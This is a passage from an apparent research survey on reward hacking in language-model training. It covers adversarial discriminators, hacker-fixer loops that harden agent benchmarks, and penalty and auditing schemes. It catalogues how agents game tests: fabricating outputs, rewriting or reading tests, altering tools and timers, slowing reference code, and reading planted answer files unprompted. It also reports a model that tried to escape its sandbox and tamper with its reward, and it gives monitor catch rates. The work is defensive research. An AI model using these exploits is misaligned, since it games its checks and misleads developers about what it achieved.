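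In generative adversarial post-training (GAPT), a discriminator learns to tell the policy's chords from those in real songs. It sees only the chords and outputs $D$, the probability that they came from the data. The reward for a sequence is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{coh}} + R_{\mathrm{rules}} - \log(1 - D),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{coh}}$ is the coherence score and $R_{\mathrm{rules}}$ contains penalties for faults such as invalid output, long silences and too much repetition. Training also includes a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output.

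The last term is 0.11 when $D$ is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.9. Unlike the logarithm in Beigi and colleagues' hacker objective, it is nearly flat when the classifier is confident that it has caught something. Raising $D$ from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the policy's reward by only 0.01. The schedule therefore has to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead, because the policy would then learn almost nothing about how to sound more natural.

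### When the discriminator learns

The discriminator starts with the same 200-step warm-up as Beigi and colleagues' auditor. After that, it trains only when the average realism term over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0. If every sequence had the same $D$, that threshold would correspond to a probability of 0.63.

The rule averages the logarithmic reward rather than the probability, so a successful exploit counts for more. In the earlier example of an exploit rated 0.95 among responses rated 0.2, the discriminator trains only once the exploit makes up 28% of the output, compared with 40% under Beigi and colleagues' schedule.

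The discriminator received 40 updates during the warm-up but only 27 during the remaining 800 policy updates, or about one for every thirty. The policy could therefore optimize against a fixed reward for most of the run. Occasional updates may be enough to keep up with new exploits, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare this schedule with a discriminator frozen after the warm-up, so the effect of the 27 later updates is unknown.

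### Better variety without worse harmony

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of outputs contains. The table shows the results for melodies from the test set and from Wikifonia, a collection of songs the policy never trained on.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
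|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human compositions | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator closed about 80% of the gap in diversity between the policy without it and the human compositions in the test set. The result held across three random seeds, with diversity averaging 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it. Average harmony on the test set rose from 0.477 to 0.497, an increase only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.017 between GAPT's seeds. The discriminator also restored diversity when Wu and colleagues replaced PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the diversity measure uses part of a model that also supplies the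 coherence reward, so an independent measure would be more convincing.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. It was rated significantly higher than ReaLchords on how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had, but not on how well the harmony matched. The musicians didn't test GAPT without its discriminator, and ReaLchords had also trained on less data and without the bonus for varied output, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the improvement came from the discriminator.

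### Freezing the classifier or updating it

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a frozen discriminator with one that keeps learning, a comparison missing from the music experiments. A small language model, the student, was trained to imitate GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, using only the teacher's text. A discriminator learned to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and its score was the student's reward. One version of the discriminator was trained on a fixed student's answers and then frozen. The student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, the student showed no sign of hacking over thousands of steps.

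The failure of Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator is some evidence against freezing an auditor, but the discriminator had never trained against an adapting opponent. Neither had Kirchner and colleagues' round 0 verifier, which also failed. The discriminator also supplied the student's main reward, whereas an auditor adjusts a reward model's score. Together, the two results suggest that freezing an auditor is much safer after several rounds of training against a hacker than before any, though a new kind of exploit could still get past it for the rest of the run.

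Updating has its own cost, because the reward for a response can change when the response doesn't. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the ideal score for a discriminator of this kind is

$$r^{*}(x,y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution of responses, $q$ is the distribution that supplies the negative examples, and $c$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another 20%. If the student gives each half the time, the first scores 1.39 points more than the second. If the student then drifts to giving the first only 20% of the time, the difference doubles to 2.77, although both answers are exactly as good as before.

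A discriminator that trains only on the latest student can also forget. Ma and colleagues counted six points at which the discriminator's accuracy on the student's new answers fell below chance. Filling half of each training batch with comparisons from earlier in the run, much as a replay buffer does, reduced the count to one. The students also improved by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points in judged comparisons, with the same amount of discriminator training. Ye and colleagues found that warming up the discriminator at the start of training helped too. Their student scored 50.8 with the warm-up and 49.0 without it, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

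### "Unlike the data" is not the same as "exploit"

This kind of label doesn't measure quality, because the score in the same formula depends only on how often the data and the policy contain each response. If an unusually good kind of answer makes up 10% of the data and 20% of the policy's output, its score is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, before adding the constant. The ordinary answers, at 90% and 80%, score 0.12, so training pushes the policy back towards them.

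The discriminator can just as easily make the opposite error. If 30% of the human answers in a dataset flatter the reader and only 20% of the policy's do, it will reward flattery. Beigi and colleagues' exploit score is at least meant to measure whether a response earned its reward, although it can also miss habits that annotators like.

Training a policy to resemble the data works well when the policy is clearly worse than the data. This is true of a student learning from a stronger teacher, and of the music policy, whose chords fitted the melody far less often than those of human composers. Even then, the goal could conflict with the task. Wu and colleagues note that composed songs rarely contain mistakes or recoveries from them, while a live accompanist needs to recover all the time. A sudden chord change that rescues a bad passage may look unnatural to the discriminator. This doesn't seem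 to have done much harm, since the policy recovered quickly when the experimenters shifted the melody to a distant key.

But the balance between the rewards does matter. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the realism term, harmony on the test set fell from 0.497 to 0.456, and diversity didn't improve. The policy's output fit the melody less well because the reward now put more weight on sounding like the data.

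### When both players settle on a new exploit

Continued training doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch every exploit. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators evolve together, "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". An evaluator can learn to reject only what its labels mark as bad. If the labels miss an exploit, further training can reinforce it in both models, because the policy earns reward for the exploit and the evaluator isn't trained to reject it.

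The risk therefore depends on where the labels come from. Exact answers, which the prover can't influence, correct Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, at least on errors that change the final answer. The music discriminator's positive examples are always human compositions, so it can't gradually learn to accept a new trick as real. An auditor that kept learning from the exploit score would have weaker protection, because its labels and inputs both come from the reward model that the policy is exploiting.

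One of Wu and colleagues' experiments shows that human data aren't always enough to stop an exploit. When they removed all the rule-based penalties, the policy learned to write invalid sequences that broke the required pattern for starting and holding a chord. These should have been easy to detect, because the discriminator was still being trained and real songs never break that pattern. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the discriminator detected them. Even if it did, the realism term can't fall below zero, so the policy could score zero on realism and still gain from a high coherence score. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output stopped the exploit, but someone had to notice the exploit and write the rule.

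## Hacker-fixer loops: patching test-based rewards

In the music experiment, a person had to notice an exploit and write the rule that stopped it. When a test script supplies the reward, language models can do both jobs. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one model attack the tests, a second repair them and a third check that legitimate solutions still passed.

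### How many tests a model can cheat

Zhong and colleagues first audited 1,968 tasks from five public benchmarks. In each task, an AI agent works at a command line, for example to configure a server or repair a program, and a test script checks whether it succeeded. The team told three frontier models to pass the tests without doing the work. The models couldn't read the tests but still cheated successfully on 323 tasks (16%), in 3,632 separate runs. A language model judged which passing runs were hacks. The team checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

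The reported share of hackable tasks varies. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026), which describes the resulting public dataset, reports 331 hackable tasks out of 1,860, a total that counts 108 tasks twice because some benchmarks overlap. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026), reports 409 hackable tasks (22%) from the same number of hacking runs and doesn't explain the increase.

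Bercovich and colleagues sorted the runs into classes, and one run can belong to several. These are the most common:

| Class of exploit | Runs | Share of all hacking runs |
|---|---|---|
| Solution passes the tests but contains no real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Agent fabricates the expected output | 1,071 | 29% |
| Solution meets the letter of the task but not its purpose | 849 | 23% |
| Agent reads the tests or an answer key | 529 | 15% |
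| Agent replaces or alters system tools | 428 | 12% |
| Trivial method happens to pass | 339 | 9% |
| Agent alters data that the tests rely on | 322 | 9% |
| Agent adds unused code to satisfy a text search | 312 | 9% |
| Agent manipulates timers or scores | 236 | 6% |

Replacing tools, altering test data and manipulating scores are forms of reward tampering, and together they account for at most 27% of the runs. Most of the rest is reward gaming, which succeeds because the test checks too little. In one task, the agent had to write a program that diagnosed disks from raw data. It wrote one that ignored the data and guessed each disk's health from the file name.

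A model that cheats when told to might not do so in training, where nobody asks it to. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how often models cheat unasked by leaving the solution and tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder marked for administrators, with a monitor that recorded every access. With no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of its runs. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced that to 15.9%. The same warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the rate was still 16.3% when the prompt told it not to read the folder. Leaked answers are easy to exploit, but the monitor can't detect any other kind of cheating, so the true rates may be higher.

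### Attack, patch and check

For each task, the hacker-fixer loop repeats three steps:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. After a failed attempt, it receives a summary of what went wrong.
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the tests or the setup of the environment to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. Otherwise, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer why the solver failed.

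The loop stops when all three attacks fail or after ten rounds. The solver must also pass the original test before the loop begins, which excludes tasks it can't do.

These agents are existing language models that are prompted, not trained, for their roles. Zhong and colleagues used the relatively weak Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The loop produces a corrected verifier rather than an auditor's probability that a response is genuine, so a developer can use the verifier in training without a gate or an exponent. A successful patch removes the reward for the exploit altogether, whereas retraining a reward model only teaches it to rank the exploit below a particular good answer.

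Instead of patching the tests, a developer could have a monitor look for cheating, but this works much less well when the agent doesn't describe what it is doing. Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each run looked. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. The AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, so a monitor with a high AUC can still miss most hacks at a low false-positive rate.

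The loop needs a test to repair, so it can't do much about flattery in open conversation, where no script defines success. It also can't fix the tests for some command-line tasks. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the test runs in a container where this leaves the same visible result as an ordinary deletion.

### Giving the hacker an advantage

A loop can patch only the exploits its hacker finds, so Zhong and colleagues made two additions that help a weak hacker and fixer cover more of them.

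The first lets the hacker read the verifier. The agent under test can't do this, and the loop withdraws the hacker's access for the last two of its ten rounds. The access helped on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics processors. Its reward is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission. On one task, the hacker raised this ratio by slowing the reference down, and obtained a reported speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Hackers in the loop used this exploit successfully twice, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro never did in 49 attempts without access to the verifier.

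The second addition is a shared pool of patches. When a fixer finds a repair that should apply to other tasks, it adds the repair to the pool, and the fixers on those tasks can adopt it. On KernelBench, fixers on 45 tasks added 171 changes to the pool. The final verifier for the first task contained contributions from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

Zhong and colleagues' goal is what they call weak-to-strong hardening, in which a weaker model builds defences that hold against a stronger one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested that a checking agent must be more powerful than the agent it checks "in a somewhat subtle sense". Reading the verifier could plausibly make the weaker model more powerful in that sense, because it gives the model information that the stronger one lacks.

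### KernelBench: one verifier for every task

All 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench use the same evaluation code, so Zhong and colleagues tested the finished defences on a single task. They collected 15 exploits from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro make 133 attempts at them. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 also each made 49 attempts without hints. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

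| Defence | Documented attacks (Gemini) | Gemini's own attacks | Opus's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 61% |
| Loop with neither addition | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Loop with shared patches | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Loop with verifier access | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Loop with both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Either addition alone blocked nearly every attack, so the experiment gives little evidence about which matters more. The loop with neither stopped in its second round because its hacker could not find another exploit, yet the resulting verifier gave no protection against Opus's own attacks. When a loop ends because the hacker fails, the hacker may just be weak.

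The zeros may also understate how often attacks succeed. An attacker that fails 49 times out of 49 could still have a true success rate as high as 6%. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a reported speed-up of at least twelve times. That threshold would miss an exploit that made a program look three times as fast, even though a policy in training would gain from it.

### When nothing checks for honest solutions

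To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the benchmark's own reference solution and checked whether it passed each patched test. The result shows why the solver matters. The fixers blocked a standard way of submitting custom code, even though the task's instructions used it as an example. The loop accepted the patches because the reference solution didn't submit code that way. The final verifier rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution by Gemini or Opus.

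One fixer did notice the problem in round 11, when it tested a typical honest program against the patches it had just imported and saw the program fail. It narrowed the defence, and the verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's. In the next round, the fixer imported the faulty patch from the pool again and undid the repair, so sharing patches evidently spreads mistakes as well as defences.

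The zeros in the table come from a version that the team repaired afterwards. They showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The repaired verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, about as many as the original, and still blocked every attack. The same repair was much less safe on an earlier version of the defences. After five rounds, it raised the success rate of Gemini's own attacks from 0% to 61%, presumably because the overly strict checks were blocking attacks that later patches would block instead.

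### Terminal Bench: reaching beyond the hacker

Terminal Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, each with its own tests. This makes it a harder test than KernelBench of whether defences also stop hackers other than the ones that prompted them. Hackers working on 100 KernelBench tasks all attack the same code, so a good patch for one task protects the rest. Terminal Bench tasks share only some routine setup code, so each loop has to find most of its task's weaknesses by itself.

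Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 tasks, this time with a language model as solver. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but that of documented attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. At least one of the eight documented attack types still worked on 92% of the tasks.

The difference probably reflects how closely each attack resembled those of the loop's hacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger relative of Gemini 3 Flash and is likely to try similar things. Human researchers devised the documented attacks, which all tamper with the tools or environment that the test script depends on. The defences therefore worked better against a stronger attacker of the same family than against an unfamiliar type of attack. Similarly, the learned auditors trained on flattery or padding barely recognised gamed code.

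Part of the improvement may also come from the tests rejecting more submissions of every kind. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%, a relative drop of 14%. The same relative drop in the pass rate of documented attacks would have taken it from 50% to about 43%, which accounts for most of the fall to 39%. For Gemini's own attacks, it would have reduced the pass rate only to about 34%, so general strictness can't explain most of that fall.

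Removing each addition in turn shows the same trade-off. The original rates differ slightly from those above because they combine three runs.

| Verifier | Documented attacks | Gemini's own attacks | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Loop with shared patches | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| Loop with verifier access | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Loop with both | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

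Without verifier access, documented attacks succeeded slightly more often after hardening. This increase could be due to chance, but it is larger and statistically significant when a judge removes honest solutions from the count. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never tried this type of attack, and that patches against other exploits made it easier by adding script code the attacks could use.

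### Moving the verifier out of reach

In that experiment, the tests ran in the same container as the agent, with the same permissions. An agent could therefore alter the tools that would later grade it, and the fixer had to anticipate each way of doing so. Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) first removed this opportunity by copying a short list of output files into a fresh container and running the tests there. They then use the loop to find the remaining weaknesses, and the fixer can edit the list of files as well as the tests.

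They used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and three stronger models to attack the hardened tasks. The table gives the per-attempt results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker on the original tests.

| Verifier | Documented attacks | Opus's own attacks | Attacks after reading the verifier | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
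| Separate container only | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Loop only | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Both | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The separate container did far more against documented attacks than the loop did without it. This explains much of the modest result in the earlier study, although the tasks, attackers and hints were different. Tampering with the grader's tools requires access to them, so a developer can prevent much of it by design without discovering each exploit. The loop helps more with tests that check too little, because a separate container doesn't make those tests stronger.

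Honest solutions also fared better than in the earlier study. A reviewing model rejects patches that change what the task requires, and the loop replays known honest solutions before a solver makes a new attempt. With none of these checks, only 71% of Opus's honest attempts passed. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed with a patch in place, but the new attempt failed because it needed a file that the patch had left off the list. The fixer restored the file and kept the defence.

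When Opus could read the hardened verifier (the last column of attacks in the table), 63% of its attempts still succeeded, and at least one of three attempts worked on 72% of the tasks. On KernelBench, 81% of its attempts succeeded with access to the verifier and none did without it. The earlier success rates of zero therefore apply only to attackers who can't see the verifier.

A policy in training can't normally read the verifier either, but unlike the attackers in these experiments, who received no score, it gets a reward after every attempt and can gradually learn what the verifier accepts. Its success at cheating might fall somewhere between the two figures, though neither study trained a policy on hardened tests. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment for future work. It would be the most useful next step, and the loop is cheap enough to make it practical. They estimate the model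 costs at about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task, excluding some of the judging and reviewing.

### What developers report

The maintainers of Terminal Bench have adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit their tasks, according to Zeng and colleagues. It is less clear whether AI companies use a trained or prompted hacker to find exploits in their own training rewards. A search turned up no developer's account of doing so, but it didn't cover every company.

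The closest example is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), which describes an automated review of all the company's reinforcement learning environments before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic also uses its models to look for ways to escape its sandboxes, but that tests containment, not the reward.

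The company had a strong reason to make the effort. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew or suspected were hackable. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. A hacker could help here because a reviewer can rerun a working exploit and see the undeserved reward, which is harder to dismiss than a monitor's warning.

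## What a detected exploit should cost

When a stricter test or an auditor catches an exploit during training, the developer must decide what reward to give the response. A reward of zero reflects that the response did nothing legitimate to deserve credit, but whether it discourages the exploit depends on the rewards other responses received, because policy-gradient methods learn by comparing responses.

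The comparison is explicit in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for test-based rewards, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As in PPO, a positive advantage makes a response more likely. Some versions leave out the division and use $r_i - \bar{r}$ alone.

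Suppose a group consists of two exploits and two honest failures, and the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. The table gives the advantages without the division.

| Reward for each exploit | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If detected exploits get a reward of 0, all four responses score the same and the policy learns nothing from them. A reward of −1 for the exploits moves the policy away from them and towards the honest attempts, even though those failed.

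A reward of zero works better when the group contains a correct answer. If one of the failures had been correct, the rewards would be 0, 0, 1 and 0, and each exploit would have an advantage of −0.25. So zeroing the reward fails to discourage exploits mainly on problems the policy can't yet solve, where the incentive to cheat is strongest. If all four responses were caught exploits, a penalty of −1 wouldn't help either, because the rewards would again be equal.

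### Paying less than an honest failure

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* turns this into a general rule. If $a$ is the reward for passing the ordinary tests and $b$ is the reward for a well-formed response that fails them, a caught exploit should get $2b - a$. This "reflected" reward is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. If all the passing responses in a group are exploits, it flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size, whether or not advantages are divided by $\sigma$.

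With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the reflected reward is the −1 in the table. In the paper's LeetCode experiments, passing code earned 3.5 and failing code that compiled earned 0.5, so a caught exploit got −2.5. Even a reward of zero would have been a mild penalty there, because it is below 0.5. It matters most that the exploit earns less than an honest failure. When GRPO divides by $\sigma$, the exact size of the penalty makes almost no difference in such a group. A reward of −0.25 also suppressed hacking in a single run.

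These experiments trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a weak check that a response could pass by supplying its own test function. Each problem's real test suite served as the strong verifier. Training ran for 40 steps from a checkpoint where about a quarter of responses already cheated. When the strong verifier checked every passing response and each detected exploit received the failure reward $b$, the hacking rate over the last ten steps was 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% in three runs. With the reflected reward, it was zero in all three.

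The difference was even larger for responses that supplied their own tests, whether or not they needed them. Up to 43% of late responses did this with the failure reward, compared with at most 0.12% with the reflected reward. A correct solution with a fake test attached still earns full reward, which helps the behavior persist.

Penalizing exploits requires a reliable verdict. If an auditor mistakes the only correct answer in a group for an exploit, a reward of zero wastes the example, while a reward of −1 trains the policy to avoid the right answer. This mistake is rare with real tests but would be more common with an auditor whose AUC is about 0.8. A developer could scale the penalty to the auditor's confidence, for example by giving a passing response a reward of $2A - 1$ instead of 1, where $A$ is now the auditor's probability that the response is genuine. A response the auditor couldn't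 classify ($A = 0.5$) would then get 0, the same as an honest failure.

### Why hacking comes back

The problems a policy can't solve also affect whether it hacks. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. Both models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt told them to.

In about the first ten steps, both models rewrote the tests in many responses but kept real assertions, which their own solutions failed. This earned little reward, so both models shifted to honest attempts for about fifteen steps. Few of those succeeded, and from around step 25 the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. The same three phases appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

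To test whether a lack of honest reward caused the return to hacking, Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Each step produced 256 responses, and the limits ranged from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models. This is good causal evidence because the problems and the available exploit stayed the same. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking.

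A multiplicative gate is vulnerable to the same shortage, because it shrinks an exploit's reward but leaves it positive. Suppose failed attempts get no reward and the auditor's probabilities match the averages measured for Adversarial Reward Auditing. With an exponent of 2, cheating earns more reward on average than honest attempts that succeed less than about 6% of the time. An exponent of 3 lowers this threshold to about 1%. With the reflected reward, cheating earns a positive reward on average only if more than half of the exploits escape detection.

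Such low success rates are realistic. Even after training without access to the tests, Llama-3.2-3B solved only 6.8% of the test problems. A gate therefore needs either a very accurate auditor or problems on which the policy can earn a reasonable amount of reward without exploits.

The order of the training problems also affects hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) built a simulator that predicts when at least half of a policy's responses will be exploits. They used it to choose among training schedules for the same problems, and found schedules that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking took over. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

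### Penalising an internal signal

Wu and Tang also tested a remedy that doesn't require a trained auditor or labelled exploits. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations outside programming, one describing gaming a measure and the other describing doing the work properly. They then averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of sentence across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. Responses that rewrote the tests scored higher along this direction than other responses, with an AUC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

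During training, each response gets a score $z$, which is the number of standard deviations its shortcut score lies above its group's average. If $z$ is positive, one version of the method subtracts $\alpha z$ from the reward, and the other multiplies the reward by

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function. Wu and Tang set $\alpha$ to 2 for both versions. They measured hacking on test problems with access to the tests, and the share of problems solved without it.

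| Training | Phi-4-mini hacking | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama-3.2-3B hacking | Llama-3.2-3B solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction blocked while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty by subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty by multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
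| Training without access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Multiplication worked best on both models and also reduced hacking, from 79% to 18% on Qwen3-4B and from 75% to 16% on Qwen3-8B. With $\alpha = 2$, it is harsher than the discount Wu and Tang describe. The sigmoid of a positive number is above one half, so the factor is negative for every response above the average.

In these experiments, passing earned 3.5 and an honest failure that compiled earned 0.5. For an exploit with $z = 1$, multiplication with $\alpha = 2$ reduces the reward to −1.6, well below that of the honest failure. With $\alpha = 1$, the exploit would still earn 0.94, more than the honest failure, and Phi-4-mini's hacking rate in that setting was 84%. Subtraction with $\alpha = 2$ leaves the exploit with 1.5, which is also more than the honest failure earns. The results therefore fit the rule from *Audit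 Where Hacks Pay* that a caught exploit should earn less than an honest failure.

The remaining 15–25% may partly come from measuring $z$ within each group. If nearly every response in a group cheats, about half of them score below the group's average and get no penalty. A developer copying the method should check which tokens the activations come from. The paper's formal description uses the last token of the prompt, which would give every response in a group the same score, so the code presumably uses activations from the responses.

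Wu and Tang acknowledge that making the tests read-only would be simpler here, so the method may be most useful where nobody can close the loophole. Deng and colleagues point out that penalising exploits that a monitor detects can also favour exploits it misses.

### Spending a small number of checks

A strong verifier can be too slow or expensive to run on every passing response. Checking a random third of them isn't enough, even with the reflected reward. Suppose every group looks like the first example and the developer checks a third of them. Each checked group then moves the policy away from exploits as strongly as each unchecked group moves it towards them, but there are twice as many unchecked groups.

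*Audit Where Hacks Pay* recommends starting with the groups that have the fewest passing responses. In a group of $K$ responses, $k$ of which pass, an uncaught exploit has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}},$$

provided that all the failures earn the same reward. With 16 responses, this is 3.75 for an exploit that is the only one to pass and 0.56 for one among twelve. Ten checks could cover one group with ten exploits or five groups with two exploits each. By the formula, the second choice removes about 3.4 times as much of the incentive to cheat.

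With a budget of a third of the passing responses, the low-pass rule eliminated nearly all hacking on LeetCode:

| Which passing responses the strong verifier checked | Hacking in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single responses chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

Each defence ran with three seeds. The low-pass rule needed about half as many checks as either random method, because the budget is a share of the passing responses and fewer passed once hacking disappeared. On held-out problems, 0.1–0.3% of responses cheated after training with this rule, compared with 49–62% after checking random groups. A single pair of runs on Countdown-Code gave a similar result, with hacking rates late in training of 0.1% and 50%, respectively.

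Checking whole groups avoids a problem with partial checks. If the verifier catches only one of the two exploits in the first example and gives it −1, the average reward falls to 0 and the other exploit's advantage doubles from 0.5 to 1. But whole-group checks weren't always better in the experiments. When the method divided by $\sigma$, checking random groups worked slightly better than checking random single responses if the penalty was mild, but much worse if it was heavy.

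The low-pass rule also needs a minimum verification budget. It worked when the verifier could check a fifth of the passing responses but failed at a tenth, with late hacking of 40% and 45% in two runs. Raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 at the smaller budget helped for about 15 steps before hacking rose again. Dividing by $\sigma$ limits the effect of a larger penalty, since no advantage in a group of 16 can fall below −3.75. Multiplying the change in the checked groups' advantages by 3.1 after the division suppressed hacking, though in only one run.

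Another option is to check responses at random and make each penalty large enough to compensate for the unchecked ones. On Countdown-Code, with the verifier checking 28% of passing responses, a caught exploit gets −5.94 instead of −0.8. Without the division by $\sigma$, this produces the same average update as checking everything. It suppressed hacking, but the solve rate on held-out problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with the low-pass rule. A full audit with the ordinary reflected reward stayed within about two points of the low-pass rule, so the loss seems to come from the noise added by rare, very large penalties.

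### Predicting whether a penalty will be enough

A developer would like to know before a long run whether the penalty and the checks will suffice. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* uses the total advantage that remains on exploits,

$$J = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in \text{exploits}} A_i,$$

measured with the policy frozen at its starting point. In the first example, the group contributes +0.25 if the exploits go uncaught, 0 if they get a reward of 0, and −0.25 if they get −1. A negative total predicts that hacking will fall below 2% by the last ten steps, and a positive one that it will stay at 10% or more.

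The sign was right in 33 of 39 runs. For 16 of these, the researchers had committed to the prediction before the run started, and 13 of those predictions held. The other three ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%, each nearer to the predicted outcome. This is a good record, but the runs came from only two environments and related designs, and the paper doesn't compare the prediction with a simpler one.

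The size of $J$ is much less informative than its sign. One checking rule produced a more negative total than the low-pass rule throughout training, yet it ended with 48% hacking, compared with 31% for the low-pass rule. The prediction can also require many checks, because it depends on knowing which passing responses are exploits. The strong verifier had checked all 5,250 passing responses in one panel of 1,000 Countdown-Code groups, while an entire training run with the low-pass rule needed about 1,400 checks. The prediction therefore makes most sense before a run much longer than these 40-step experiments, or for comparing many designs on one panel.

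### Penalising only part of a reward

A single verdict on a whole response is crude when part of it is good. A padded answer may contain a correct explanation, and a developer would rather penalise only the padding. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *IR³* with a model that has already learned to hack.

The first step is to reconstruct a reward that explains how training changed the model. A network learns to pick out the trained model's response from among the starting model's responses, and its scores serve as the reconstructed reward. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few active features, then splits this reward into a sum of contributions from each feature. Features with unusually large contributions on known examples of hacking form the hacking part $R_{\mathrm{hack}}$, and the rest form the clean part $R_{\mathrm{clean}}$.

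The developer can then retrain the model in three ways:

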